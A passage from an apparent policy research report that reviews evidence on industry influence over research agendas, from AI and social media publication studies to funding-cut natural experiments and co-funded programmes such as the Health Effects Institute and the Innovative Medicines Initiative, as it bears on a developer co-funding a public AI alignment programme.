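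Industry funded about 10 per cent of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies about 51 per cent. The industry share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies may have begun publishing more through their own websites and other outlets, so the fall does not necessarily mean they had less influence.

Industry-funded papers received more citations than the rest:

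| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The study's most striking result is less reliable. Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 per cent of those with public or non-profit funding and 2 per cent of the rest. These figures match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The industry-funded group had an h-index of 570 and the public and non-profit group had one of 893, so a paper with public or non-profit funding needed many more citations to count as high-impact. The measure also favours small groups. If a group doubled in size and its citation pattern stayed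 the same, its h-index would less than double, so its percentage would fall.

The median is a fairer comparison, and industry still leads by about two to one. But companies may fund teams that would have been widely cited anyway. Some industry papers also introduce tools that thousands of researchers use, such as Meta's software library PyTorch. Many researchers who cite PyTorch would have studied the same question without it.

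Gnewuch and colleagues also claim that industry-funded research is more insular, but their data do not show that it is the most insular of the three groups. Its share of citations to other industry-funded papers was two percentage points above the average across the groups, and the other two groups cited their own papers at rates further above average. There is weak evidence that industry-funded papers have a narrower focus, as 77 per cent of their citations went to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75 per cent for publicly funded papers and 72 per cent for the rest. Publicly funded papers also leaned more towards theory.

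These results bear on agenda bias mainly indirectly. If newcomers learn from the papers they see most often, as in Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection, a twofold lead in citations could gradually spread the topics that industry funds. The study does not test whether that happened, and its data end in 2022, before most of the public alignment programmes began.

### Missing disclosures in AI papers

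All such counts depend on researchers reporting their funding, which AI conferences have not always required. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) point out in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on natural language processing, had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement in its code of ethics. They propose adding a simple statement or checkbox to the submission form.

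Bosten and Kleinberg avoided the problem by using authors' affiliations, which papers do print. Of 58,687 papers from 2000 to 2024, 27.65 per cent had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36 per cent in 2022. It was higher at the most prestigious conferences than at workshops, which could reflect the quality of the companies' work, their preference for prominent venues, or both. But this method does not detect company grants to professors who work only for a university.

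Estimates of industry's share of AI research depend heavily on definitions. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* gives an industry share of 13.3 per cent for ACL papers in 2022, about a third of Bosten and Kleinberg's figure for the same year. The two counts presumably differ in which venues and companies they include. Anyone who reports such a share therefore has to explain what counted as industry and what counted as involvement.

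Researchers can also depend on companies without any formal tie. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, by Will Aitken and three co-authors, surveyed 100 papers from one leading conference in 2022. Of these, 87 used a pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all such models. The paper did not treat this as proof of capture, noting that it is extremely difficult to distinguish capture from a mutually beneficial collaboration without evidence of intent or a counterfactual.

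Researchers may omit their industry ties from disclosures because they think the ties are unimportant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found papers on technology whose authors acknowledged industry funding but declared no competing interests. They guess that many researchers do not believe such funding affects their choice of topic.

### Industry ties and topics in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, released in January 2026 by Joseph Bak-Coleman and three co-authors, examines the closest analogue to the charge against the Alignment Project. It compares the topics of papers with and without industry ties, a direct way to look for agenda bias.

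The team searched *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals for papers that mentioned social media or a major platform in the title or abstract. They kept a core group of 295 papers, by 1,210 authors, that drew on the same earlier literature. The sample is small but influential, with more than 53,000 citations and 745 mentions in policy documents.

The team looked for years in which Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed, funded or collaborated with each author. They used a public database of research papers and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand against other sources. A paper counted as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had a connection within the journal's reporting period, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. A connection to one company counted even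 if the paper was about another company's platform.

| Evidence of a tie | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| Any tie visible in the paper | 20% |
| Any disclosable tie, including those in public records | 49% |

Allowing for the margin of error, the last figure is between 43 and 55 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a disclosable tie.

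This definition of industry influence is broad. The most common tie was past collaboration, so a ten-author paper could count because one author had written something with a Google employee three years earlier. Only 21 per cent of individual authors had any tie. The 49 per cent figure therefore does not mean that companies paid for half the papers or had any say in them.

However, the team probably missed many ties. When they compared the public records with the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded those editors. Gifts, consulting and shareholdings are even harder to find. Some of the missing ties would belong to people the team had already identified as having ties, so the true share of papers is not necessarily several times higher than the team's figure.

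Industry ties were also common among editors and reviewers. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with a recent tie, and the published papers disclosed none of these ties. Of 82 reviewers who agreed to be named, about 30 per cent had such ties. Assuming that anonymous reviewers were similar, the team estimated that 80 per cent of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This figure is less certain than the 49 per cent, because named reviewers may differ from anonymous ones.

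The team compared topics by grouping papers that cited the same earlier work, which produced five clusters of 31 to 82 papers. If industry ties were unrelated to topic, about 49 per cent of the papers in each cluster should have had them.

| Topic | Share with industry ties, compared with 49% overall |
|---|---|
| Misinformation sharing | Higher |
| Mental health | About the same |
| Social network analysis | About the same |
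| Political behaviour | About the same |
| Platform dynamics | Lower |

The two exceptions are what we would expect if companies preferred research that did not blame their products. The misinformation cluster had many experiments on why people share false headlines, which directs attention to users' choices. Research on platform dynamics examines how networks are structured and how information moves through them, so it is more likely to reveal harm from the platform's own design. But industry ties were not unusually rare in research on mental health, which could also embarrass social media companies, and this suggests that companies do not simply avoid every threatening topic.

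Industry support may also have increased the total attention paid to misinformation sharing. Papers on this topic had about half as many citations each as papers on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar total academic citations and the misinformation papers received considerably more public attention.

The team acknowledged that they could not tell whether industry connections had changed what scientists chose to study or whether companies had supported scientists who already preferred certain topics. Nor could they tell whether ties help scientists become prominent or companies seek out scientists who already are. Both influence and selection could narrow a field, but a public programme would need a different remedy for each. Rules that protect grant holders' freedom would help if companies were changing scientists' choices, but not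 if companies were selecting scientists who already shared their preferences.

In a cluster of 31 papers, chance alone could easily produce a share of tied papers anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The papers are also not independent of one another. The top 10 per cent of authors accounted for 79 per cent of all years of industry support, so a single prolific group with a long-standing tie to Meta could make a whole topic look industry-connected. The study covers only prestigious journals, and the pattern might differ elsewhere.

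Bak-Coleman and his co-authors disclosed their own connections to industry in detail. One had worked on a project with a $50,000 Meta grant but received none of the money, and two belonged to a research centre that had taken funding and computing credits from Microsoft. Even researchers critical of industry influence can find it hard to work in this field without some contact with the companies.

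Social media research is a useful but imperfect analogy for alignment research. In both fields, companies control systems that outsiders want to study, and some questions threaten their business more than others. Research on why users share false headlines resembles lab-compatible research, since a platform could act on it by adding a warning label without changing anything else. However, the social media companies dealt with researchers directly, whereas in the Alignment Project, AISI wrote the agenda and a public body acted as an intermediary between the developers and the applicants throughout.

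### What a study of a public programme would need

None of these studies followed a public programme before and after a developer joined it. Strauss and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues examined what companies publish, while the other studies looked at researchers with company money, affiliations or past collaborations. A developer could distort its own research, and that of academics it paid directly, without affecting a fund that officials run. It could also influence such a fund in ways that none of these datasets would show.

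Co-funding would be particularly easy to miss. Gnewuch and colleagues searched acknowledgements for company names, but researchers with an Alignment Project grant may thank only the Alignment Project, as Baines and colleagues did. Searching there for OpenAI or Anthropic would miss such a paper, and an analyst might well class it as publicly funded. The "independent" comparison group would then include work that developers helped pay for, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller.

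Bosten and Kleinberg propose comparing the same authors' publications before and after they become affiliated with a company. An analyst could adapt this design to the Alignment Project by comparing publications from before and after the grant decisions, both for the 60 funded teams and for the 41 that were shortlisted but received nothing, if AISI released their names. If the funded teams moved towards topics that suit the developers and the others did not, the grants would be a plausible cause. Separating the developers' influence from AISI's would require a similar comparison for a fund without developer money, such as the Challenge Fund.

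## Surveys, reviews and natural experiments on who pays for science

Researchers have studied industry funding in medicine, food and energy for much longer than in AI. Much of this work, like the publication studies, compares scientists who have company money with those who do not. A few teams have come closer to finding causes by tracking what happens when public money disappears or by estimating how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's research.

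### Reviews of industry sponsorship

In 2018 Alice Fabbri of the University of Sydney and her colleagues Lai, Grundy and Bero published a review of agenda bias across all fields. They searched three databases and found 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research questions (University of Sydney, 2018). The industries included tobacco, drugs, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol (Medical Xpress, *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed*, 2018).

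| Type of study | Number | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of topics by sponsor | 19 | Industry favours research on products and activities it can sell |
| Studies of companies' internal documents | 7 | Companies promoted topics that supported their policy and legal positions |
| Surveys of and interviews with researchers | 10 | Researchers generally knew that sponsorship could affect research priorities |

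Food companies, for example, tend to sponsor research on single nutrients rather than whole diets, which helps them market manufactured products, as Fabbri explained in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. In another study, Fabbri and colleagues sorted food-industry projects by the health risk they examined. About 40 per cent focused on a lack of exercise and 10 per cent on highly processed food (*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 2019). The social media study found a similar lean towards users' behaviour and away from the product.

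These comparisons show what companies choose to fund, but they can't show that the whole field neglects processed food, because public funders may have left exercise to industry and spent more on diet.

The seven studies of internal documents are better evidence of intent, because the documents record what companies were trying to achieve. But they seldom become public without a lawsuit. American cases against tobacco companies in the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages, according to *The ‘snowball effect’* (2021), a study of researchers who took alcohol-industry money early in their careers. For the Alignment Project, the equivalent would be the developers' internal discussions of why they joined and what they hoped to support.

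The better-known Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, compares the results of company-sponsored drug and device studies with those of other studies. It examines bias in results, so it cannot show which questions nobody studied.

### What researchers report about their own choices

David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey in 1996 of 2,052 life scientists at 50 American universities, about 65 per cent of those they had contacted. Of the 28 per cent who had research support from industry, 35 per cent had considered commercial prospects when choosing topics, compared with 14 per cent of those without it.

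Those percentages imply that about half of the scientists who considered commercial prospects had no industry support, because the unsupported group was much larger. Company grants were therefore not the only reason scientists considered commercial prospects.

The gap between 35 and 14 per cent has two possible explanations. Companies might have chosen scientists who already considered commercial prospects, in which case all 35 in every 100 would have done so without the money. Or companies might have funded scientists regardless of their interests, in which case 14 in every 100 would have considered commercial prospects anyway and the other 21 did so because of the money. Blumenthal and colleagues questioned each scientist only once, so their results fit both explanations.

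In a 2005 study of 1,967 tenured professors in Norway, Magnus Gulbrandsen and Jens-Christian Smeby found that those with industry funding were more likely to describe their research as applied. These professors also collaborated more, published more and reported more commercial results, such as patents. The higher output suggests that company money does not necessarily crowd out academic work. But the same difficulty arises here, because companies may prefer professors who are already productive and do applied research, and a single survey cannot show what the professors were doing before they received the money.

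*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (2021) points out that researchers may not notice what shapes their choices, which is a further weakness of asking them about influence. This could help explain why some studies of industry and universities find that academic agendas shift towards private needs, while others find no significant change. Most of these studies also look only at researchers with direct links to companies, so they would miss an influence that the whole field shares.

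### When public money disappears

Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, avoided part of this problem by studying funding cuts that individual scientists had not caused. They used records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including everyone the grants paid, from professors to students. They linked these people to patents and biomedical papers, and used confidential census and tax data to trace their later jobs.

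The team then searched for sudden drops in federal money for narrow fields, such as research on cardiovascular disease. A funding programme qualified if its budget fell by at least 40 per cent in a year and later recovered, and had not changed by more than 30 per cent in either of the two previous years. Sixty-one programmes qualified. About 1,300 people had received more than half of their funding from one of them, and the team compared these people with about 16,700 who relied on programmes that never had such a drop.

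Temporary cuts are useful here because they are unlikely to result from a field running out of ideas. Babina and colleagues learned from interviews and case studies that an agency had typically cut one programme to increase another. They checked that the two groups had followed similar paths before the cut, then measured how far they diverged afterwards. If the groups would otherwise have stayed on parallel paths, the divergence is the effect of the cut.

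| Outcome for affected researchers | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Spending from federal grants | Down 28% |
| Total research funding | Down 14% |
| All biomedical publications | Down 15% |
| Publications on basic research | Down 26% |
| Publications later cited in patents | Up 29% |
| Yearly chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Yearly chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Down about 80% |

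The fall in basic research is one of the more reliable results, since it holds under several ways of calculating the margin of error and the fall in total publications does not. The patent result is less dramatic than it looks because patents are rare. A rise of 0.26 percentage points, from an average of 0.23 per cent, is equivalent to about three more inventors a year among the 1,300 people affected.

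Researchers replaced part of the lost federal money with private money. In fields where companies were already active, private funding rose by about 29 per cent, although this estimate is imprecise. Babina and colleagues think contracts explain much of what followed. Federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or commercialise their results, while companies' contracts often give the companies broad rights. When a private firm owned a researcher's patent, that firm had funded the researcher in over 40 per cent of cases, compared with the 1.6 per cent expected by chance.

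The design cannot fully separate the effect of a smaller budget from the effect of a different funder. The private share of researchers' funding rose by only three percentage points on average, which seems too little to double patenting unless a minority of researchers came to depend heavily on companies.

For alignment research, the nearest equivalent would be a government withdrawing its money and leaving researchers to seek replacements from developers. Adding OpenAI's money to a public fund is different, because no researcher loses public support. The contract mechanism also applies less well, since the Alignment Project lets researchers keep their intellectual property. The split between basic and applied research does not match the split between incompatible and lab-compatible research, since a basic result such as a theorem may suit a developer and applied work such as chip monitoring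 may not.

In 2001 President George W. Bush created a natural experiment by restricting federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Furman and colleagues compared American publications on the subject with those from other countries, before and after the restriction. According to Myers (2016), in *The Direction of Biomedical Science*, the Americans fell behind by 30 to 40 per cent, then caught up in later years, largely by working with scientists abroad. A major funder can therefore slow research on a topic by excluding it, but the effect may fade if researchers can find partners elsewhere.

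Myers notes that such studies are rare because most policies lack a clear comparison. For example, the BRAIN Initiative, a large American programme on the brain and its disorders, affects so many fields that it is hard to say how they would have developed without it. The Alignment Project has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since its eleven priority areas range from cryptography to cognitive science.

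A larger loss of funding lasted for decades. The US Department of Defense was the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering between 1945 and 1970, but cut its spending by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) links these cuts to later declines in the numbers of university scientists and new PhDs, and in research output. Scientists whom the department had funded early in their careers were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Fewer PhDs also entered the defence industry. A dominant funder can evidently affect who enters a field as well as what people already in it study. But the Alignment Project has much less influence over alignment research, which has other large funders.

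### The price of changing direction

Funding can change a research agenda by persuading scientists to switch topics or by attracting scientists who already work on the funder's topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to persuade scientists to switch. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues calls with money set aside for particular areas. Myers used scientists' decisions about whether to answer these calls to measure how far they would move from their existing topics for money.

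The first step was to measure how close each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. Myers used a text-matching algorithm that gives each topic in a document a weight:

weight = emphasis on the topic in that document ÷ √(how common the topic is in all documents)

To compare two documents, the algorithm multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the results. Each shared topic's contribution is divided by how common the topic is, so with equal emphasis, a topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score. Two papers about Zika virus therefore score as much more alike than two papers that merely mention cells.

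In the second step, Myers modelled scientists as weighing the expected benefit of applying against the effort it would take. The benefit depends on the money on offer and the likely number of competitors, and the effort rises with the distance between the call and the scientist's earlier work. Myers could then use data on who applied to which calls to estimate how much extra money would make up for a given distance.

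Getting a scientist to change research direction by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, took a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early draft in which Myers put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small". Myers illustrates the scale with virologists who have tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Their closest next project might be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away would be a monkey trial of a DNA vaccine against a virus related to HIV.

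Scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended far more on how closely a call matched their earlier work than on its budget, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). They were much more likely to apply if the call matched their research almost exactly, and this effect was about 100 times larger for the closest one per cent of matches than for matches at the 80th percentile. A larger budget increased applications only modestly.

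The estimate may not apply equally to every topic. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, which tend to be areas that scientists find less attractive. Moving scientists into a popular area might cost less. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted calls were more productive, which may more than offset the extra expense.

Outside groups can also influence a public agenda without paying into the fund, as the NIH's calls show. Members of Congress ask the agency for research on particular diseases, and Myers cites work by Hegde and Sampat that links lobbying by disease groups to these requests and eventually to the grants awarded. The agency's staff weaken this pressure by writing broader calls. When Congress asked for research on Zika, the call covered a wide range of dangerous microbes. A developer could likewise try to influence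 the Alignment Project's agenda by talking to ministers.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tested persuasion more directly with a survey experiment. They asked professors at leading American research universities to imagine unexpectedly receiving a grant, and varied its size and length at random. The professors then chose from five ways the grant might change their work, including taking on riskier projects, working faster and moving further from their current topics. Because the grants were randomly assigned, differences in the answers could not come from different kinds of people applying for different grants.

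Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 per cent altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not those without job security, more willing to take risks. The larger the grant, the more likely professors were to build on their existing work rather than explore.

Myers and Tham concluded that the design of a grant matters more for who seeks it than for what recipients do with it. But the professors in their experiment were answering a question about hypothetical money that was free of conditions and could support any project. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how they would respond to a grant tied to a developer's preferred topic.

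### Energy centres funded by fossil-fuel companies

Some universities receive company money through research centres rather than individual contracts, an arrangement a little closer to a pooled fund. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, studied 26 such centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They collected about 1.17 million sentences mentioning particular energy sources and scored their tone with VADER, a rule-based program that rates text as positive or negative.

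Almond and colleagues found that centres that relied heavily on fossil-fuel companies wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy. Their tone was as favourable as that of the American Gas Association, an industry group. Centres less dependent on such money wrote more positively about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas. The fossil-funded centres were also more positive in passages that named their own funders. Readers often had no way to know about the funding, since only 23 per cent of the reports from Columbia, MIT and Stanford between 2009 and 2020 acknowledged a funder.

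Jason Bordoff, who works at Columbia's centre and has an obvious interest in the matter, and the economist Geoffrey Heal disputed these results in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025). Some of their objections are easy to check. They point out that VADER scores the tone of a whole sentence rather than its attitude to gas, so a sentence about being happy to have got rid of natural gas would count as positive.

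They also found that about a third of the "sentences" from Columbia were not sentences. One of the highest-scoring passages was a list of references, and another ran together remarks on Middle East peace and gas prices from two columns of text. When Bordoff and Heal gave ChatGPT the 1,556 Columbia passages that mentioned natural gas and asked about the attitude to gas in each, it rated 24 per cent as positive, compared with 68 per cent under VADER.

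This seriously weakens any claim about how favourable Columbia's reports are. The gap between centres could still be real, since if VADER exaggerated positive tone by the same amount everywhere, the gap would remain. Bordoff and Heal reported new scores only for Columbia, so someone would have to rescore the other centres' reports in the same way to find out.

Some of the original results also count against the main claim. The centres with less fossil funding were more positive about oil, and most of the companies concerned earn far more from oil than from gas. These centres were also more positive about gas than about wind power. Bordoff and Heal fault the original paper for giving these results little attention.

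Their other main objection is that Columbia's centre studies energy markets and geopolitics, while many of the centres it was compared with, which have less fossil funding, concentrate on climate change. A report on Russian gas exports will describe gas differently from a report on methane leaks. If the difference in tone reflects this difference in topics, the case for outcome bias is weaker, but agenda bias remains possible. Fossil-fuel companies may have chosen to fund centres that study gas markets, or their money may have encouraged centres to do so. Almond and colleagues did not claim to distinguish these explanations. They acknowledged that they had no causal evidence, as Bordoff and Heal (2025) note in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*.

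In *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) point to a further paper, from September 2025, that rejects the conclusion that funding influenced the centre's research. They also describe donations to the centre as general-use gifts, which it can allocate as it likes. OpenAI gave a similar assurance about its own grant, but in both cases the recipient still knows who is paying.

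Few studies have examined oil and gas funding. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* reports that six researchers reviewed thousands of articles on industry funding and found only a handful about oil and gas companies. The researchers saw a pattern of industry influence even in that handful, but with so few studies, it is hard to check a disputed result like the one on energy centres.

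### What carries over to a co-funded programme

Most of these findings concern companies that paid researchers or research centres directly. In the Alignment Project, OpenAI was a minority contributor to a pool that AISI ran, so joint public and industry programmes are a closer match. A company that signs its own contracts can choose a researcher and negotiate over the topic, so the figures from Blumenthal's survey probably overstate the influence a minority contributor could have.

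Myers's estimate also suggests that the sums involved are too small to redirect many established scientists. At an extra $1 million a year for each scientist, OpenAI's $7.5 million would move seven or eight people by one standard deviation for a single year. The Project could not have offered such a premium under its £1 million grant limit, because four times its average grant of £450,000 would be £1.8 million.

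Getting a mathematician to change topics may cost less than getting a biomedical scientist to do so, since the scientist may need more than $100,000 of new equipment. But even if the true cost were a third of Myers's figure, OpenAI's entire grant would redirect only about two dozen people for a year, and would leave nothing for the research they would have done otherwise. Small grants are therefore more likely to go to researchers whose work already fits than to change what researchers want to study.

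Selection can still change a field even when nobody changes their method for money, as in Holman and Bruner's model. Its effects may also last, because people who build a career on monitoring AI agents will not easily move to another subject when the grant ends. And if scientists respond much more to how well a call matches their work than to its budget, a developer that influenced the list of priority areas could affect who applied without contributing much money.

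Lab-compatible and incompatible research can also be very similar. An expert in secure computing could use almost the same methods to protect a company's model from thieves as to verify a capability limit. Myers's algorithm would probably rate the two projects as similar, since they would share many rare technical terms. Researchers like this could switch easily, and a modest grant or a hint about what a funder wanted might persuade them to.

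Myers measured distance from a scientist's earlier papers, and students choosing a first research topic have few or none, so they have even less to give up. The decline in new PhDs after the American military withdrew its money suggests that funding matters a great deal at that stage. A developer's contribution to a public fund could therefore affect the doctoral students and junior researchers whom grant holders hire more than it affects the grant holders themselves.

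## Earlier programmes paid for jointly by government and industry

Earlier jointly funded programmes differed widely in how much say they gave companies over the research. Vehicle makers supply half the core budget of the Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution, but have no vote on its projects. Drug companies drafted the research topics for Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative. Amazon split the cost of a programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which kept the company out of peer review.

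### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of car companies agreed that they needed a better way to produce science they could trust. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit that studies how vehicle emissions affect health. The EPA provides half of HEI's core funds and vehicle makers provide the rest. The agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

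In a presentation, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) describes the firewall between its sponsors and its research. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board's members, but the board appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors. A Research Committee selects all projects by competition, and a Review Committee, which has no part in the selection, examines every finished study. HEI publishes all results, positive or negative, with the reviewers' commentary, so a sponsor can't suppress a finding it dislikes.

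Sponsors have their best chance of influence when board members are chosen. A car company could object to a candidate who seemed likely to favour damaging research, but the EPA could equally object to one who seemed likely to protect the companies. This mutual check works because the EPA and the companies want different things. It would work less well for research on pausing AI, since the British government has itself rejected a pause. If both the government and the developers had to approve the board, it might have no member who wanted the subject studied.

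HEI's founders limited its remit to the health effects of pollution, so it was never likely to fund a study of whether cities should have fewer cars. But it does fund research that its industry sponsors may not welcome. It has funded studies of diesel exhaust, carbon monoxide, ozone and fine particles, and findings on any of these can lead to stricter vehicle emission limits. In this respect, its research is more like work on limiting AI capabilities than work on better ways to monitor AI systems.

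The companies had a good reason to help pay for HEI. The EPA could limit pollution whether or not they cooperated, so they gained from making the evidence accurate. AI developers, by contrast, face no established system of capability limits, and research on such limits might make one more likely. HEI shows that an industry will sometimes help pay for research that could lead to limits on its products, but perhaps only when those limits are coming anyway.

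Programmes with this kind of independence can be slow to produce results. *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed HEI's structure, research quality and costs. By then the EPA and 24 manufacturers were paying for 49 projects, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and HEI had completed four. A delay of several years matters more for research on AI models, which developers replace every few months, than for research on a pollutant.

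### The Six Cities study as a test of independence

HEI's best-known test concerned a study that had already caused a political fight. In 1993, Harvard researchers who had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities reported that people in the more polluted cities died sooner. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data, also linked fine particles to higher death rates. The Harvard results then played a critical part in setting the US limit on fine particles.

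*Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study, Part I* (Krewski, Burnett and colleagues, 2005) says that the EPA, industry and nongovernmental organisations all called for an independent reanalysis. Congress also asked HEI to carry one out, according to DieselNet, a website on diesel engines and emissions.

Daniel Krewski led the team, which worked in two stages, according to the Health Effects Institute (HEI). It first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. It then tested whether other statistical models and methods gave similar results. The *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, which HEI published in July 2000, reproduced the original findings and still found the link between particles and deaths under the alternative methods.

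An institute that took half its core money from vehicle makers had therefore confirmed evidence for a rule that would cost polluting industries money. This is good evidence against outcome bias, at least in this case, but much weaker evidence about agenda bias, because the sponsors had asked for the study, so HEI did not have to insist on an unwelcome topic. The EPA also had a strong interest in seeing the results confirmed, so either answer would have disappointed one of the main sponsors. A harder test would be a project that neither the EPA nor the companies wanted.

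A later HEI study extended the follow-up of the Cancer Society group to 18 years and covered 116 cities. The institute has also applied its model to energy. In the Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025), it credits its research with a critical role in informing American air quality standards. This is a self-assessment, but opposing sides had asked for the reanalysis, which suggests that many of them trusted the institute.

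### How drug companies set topics in the Innovative Medicines Initiative

The European Union took nearly the opposite approach with the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, launched it in 2008 with EFPIA, the trade association for Europe's drug companies. The first phase had a budget of €2 billion, split equally between the two. The second phase, IMI2, began in 2014 with €3.276 billion, of which the EU supplied half. EFPIA's companies committed €1.425 billion, and other organisations could contribute up to €213 million. The companies mainly provided staff time and the use of laboratories rather than cash.

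Officials intended industry to lead. They asked EFPIA to prepare the strategic research agenda, and companies drafted the text of each topic. The European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024), by the consultancy Prognos, describes the procedure. Anyone could suggest a topic through IMI's website, and the Commission, national representatives and a scientific committee commented on the drafts. But in 16 of IMI2's 23 calls, a group of companies had to commit to a topic before the call opened. Universities, small firms and patient groups then competed to work with those companies.

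Independent experts assessed the applications to IMI. This partly shielded the choice of teams from company influence, but not the choice of topics, which came earlier. If officials proposed ten topics and companies agreed to support six, the experts could fairly choose the best team for each of the six, but the other four topics would still receive nothing. A member of IMI's scientific committee told two NGOs, Corporate Europe Observatory and Global Health Advocates, that if the committee suggested a socially useful project and no company would match the public money, the project would not happen.

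The NGOs published that account in Corporate Europe Observatory's *More private than public* (2020). They also found that the seven groups that developed call topics had as many as 20 company representatives for each one from the Commission or the scientific committee. The governing board was more balanced, with five members each from the Commission and industry. Its decisions needed 75 per cent of the votes, so either side could block them.

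### The argument over what the initiative funded

The NGOs compared IMI's projects with 25 areas that the World Health Organization had listed in 2013 as priorities for new medicines. They counted 17 projects on Alzheimer's disease, 12 on diabetes and 10 on cancer, all areas in which companies were already investing heavily. Seven of the 25 areas had no project, including newborn health and severe bleeding after childbirth. They also found no project directly about HIV or malaria.

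By contrast, the official evaluation reports that 80 IMI2 projects, with €2.2 billion committed to them, addressed 11 of 12 priority areas. The two counts differ partly because the NGOs used the WHO's full list and included projects from both phases, whereas the official measure counted only WHO priorities that also appeared in IMI2's own research agenda. A disease that industry left out of the agenda could not lower the official score. The NGOs' list is therefore better for detecting agenda bias, although their method was crude. They searched project descriptions for keywords and recorded nothing for ischaemic heart disease, even though IMI listed three projects on cardiovascular disease.

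In a public reply reported by Fierce Biotech, IMI said the Commission had chosen to fund HIV research through other programmes after being criticised for funding the same topics in several places. That is a fair point, and topics missing from the Alignment Project may likewise be funded elsewhere. The NGOs replied that the main alternative covered clinical trials, which left gaps in earlier research, and that the programmes were poorly coordinated.

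IMI also pointed to €300 million for 12 projects on Ebola and related diseases, and to Johnson & Johnson's investment in a vaccine with no foreseeable profit. The NGOs complained about the timing, because Ebola had not been in the original research agenda and the money came only after the 2014 outbreak in West Africa.

On 25 May, according to The Pharma Letter's *EFPIA slams Corporate Europe Observatory report on the Innovative Medicines Initiative* (2020), EFPIA called the NGOs' report a "biased, misrepresentation" of the initiative. The statement listed scientific results from more than 100 projects, including 69 new drug targets and eight clinical trial networks. These results count against a claim that IMI achieved little, but the NGOs' main criticism was that it had chosen the wrong subjects.

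Defenders could also cite the private money that IMI attracted. An evaluation of nine completed projects found that each euro from the EU brought in €1.64 from industry, and that the projects had produced 546 papers, according to Research Professional News (2016). In *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*, two of IMI's own executives, Laverty and Meulien (2019), credited the programme with "radical collaboration" between groups that had seldom worked together.

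Industry money adds to research only if companies would not have spent it on the same work anyway. The NGOs found an earlier EFPIA statement that IMI projects would in some cases "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". Where that was true, public money subsidised work that companies already planned to do.

Official evaluators raised the problem of control before the NGOs did. The 2017 evaluation of IMI2, as quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, found agenda-setting "not transparent and too much top-down industry driven". It also found no example of IMI bringing a new treatment to patients. Yet the evaluators thought the partnership was well governed and praised it for building trust between competing companies. By 2024 IMI2 had met most of its targets and produced 439 "assets", such as databases and potential drug targets, compared with a goal of 50. That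 goal may have been too low, and none of these figures measures whether the programme chose the right topics.

### A rejected topic on epidemics

Industry's rejection of one topic at IMI is unusually good evidence of how a co-funder can affect an agenda. According to minutes of IMI's governing board from March 2018, the Commission proposed "biopreparedness", meaning readiness for epidemics, as a regulatory topic. Industry rejected the idea two years before Covid-19 spread across the world.

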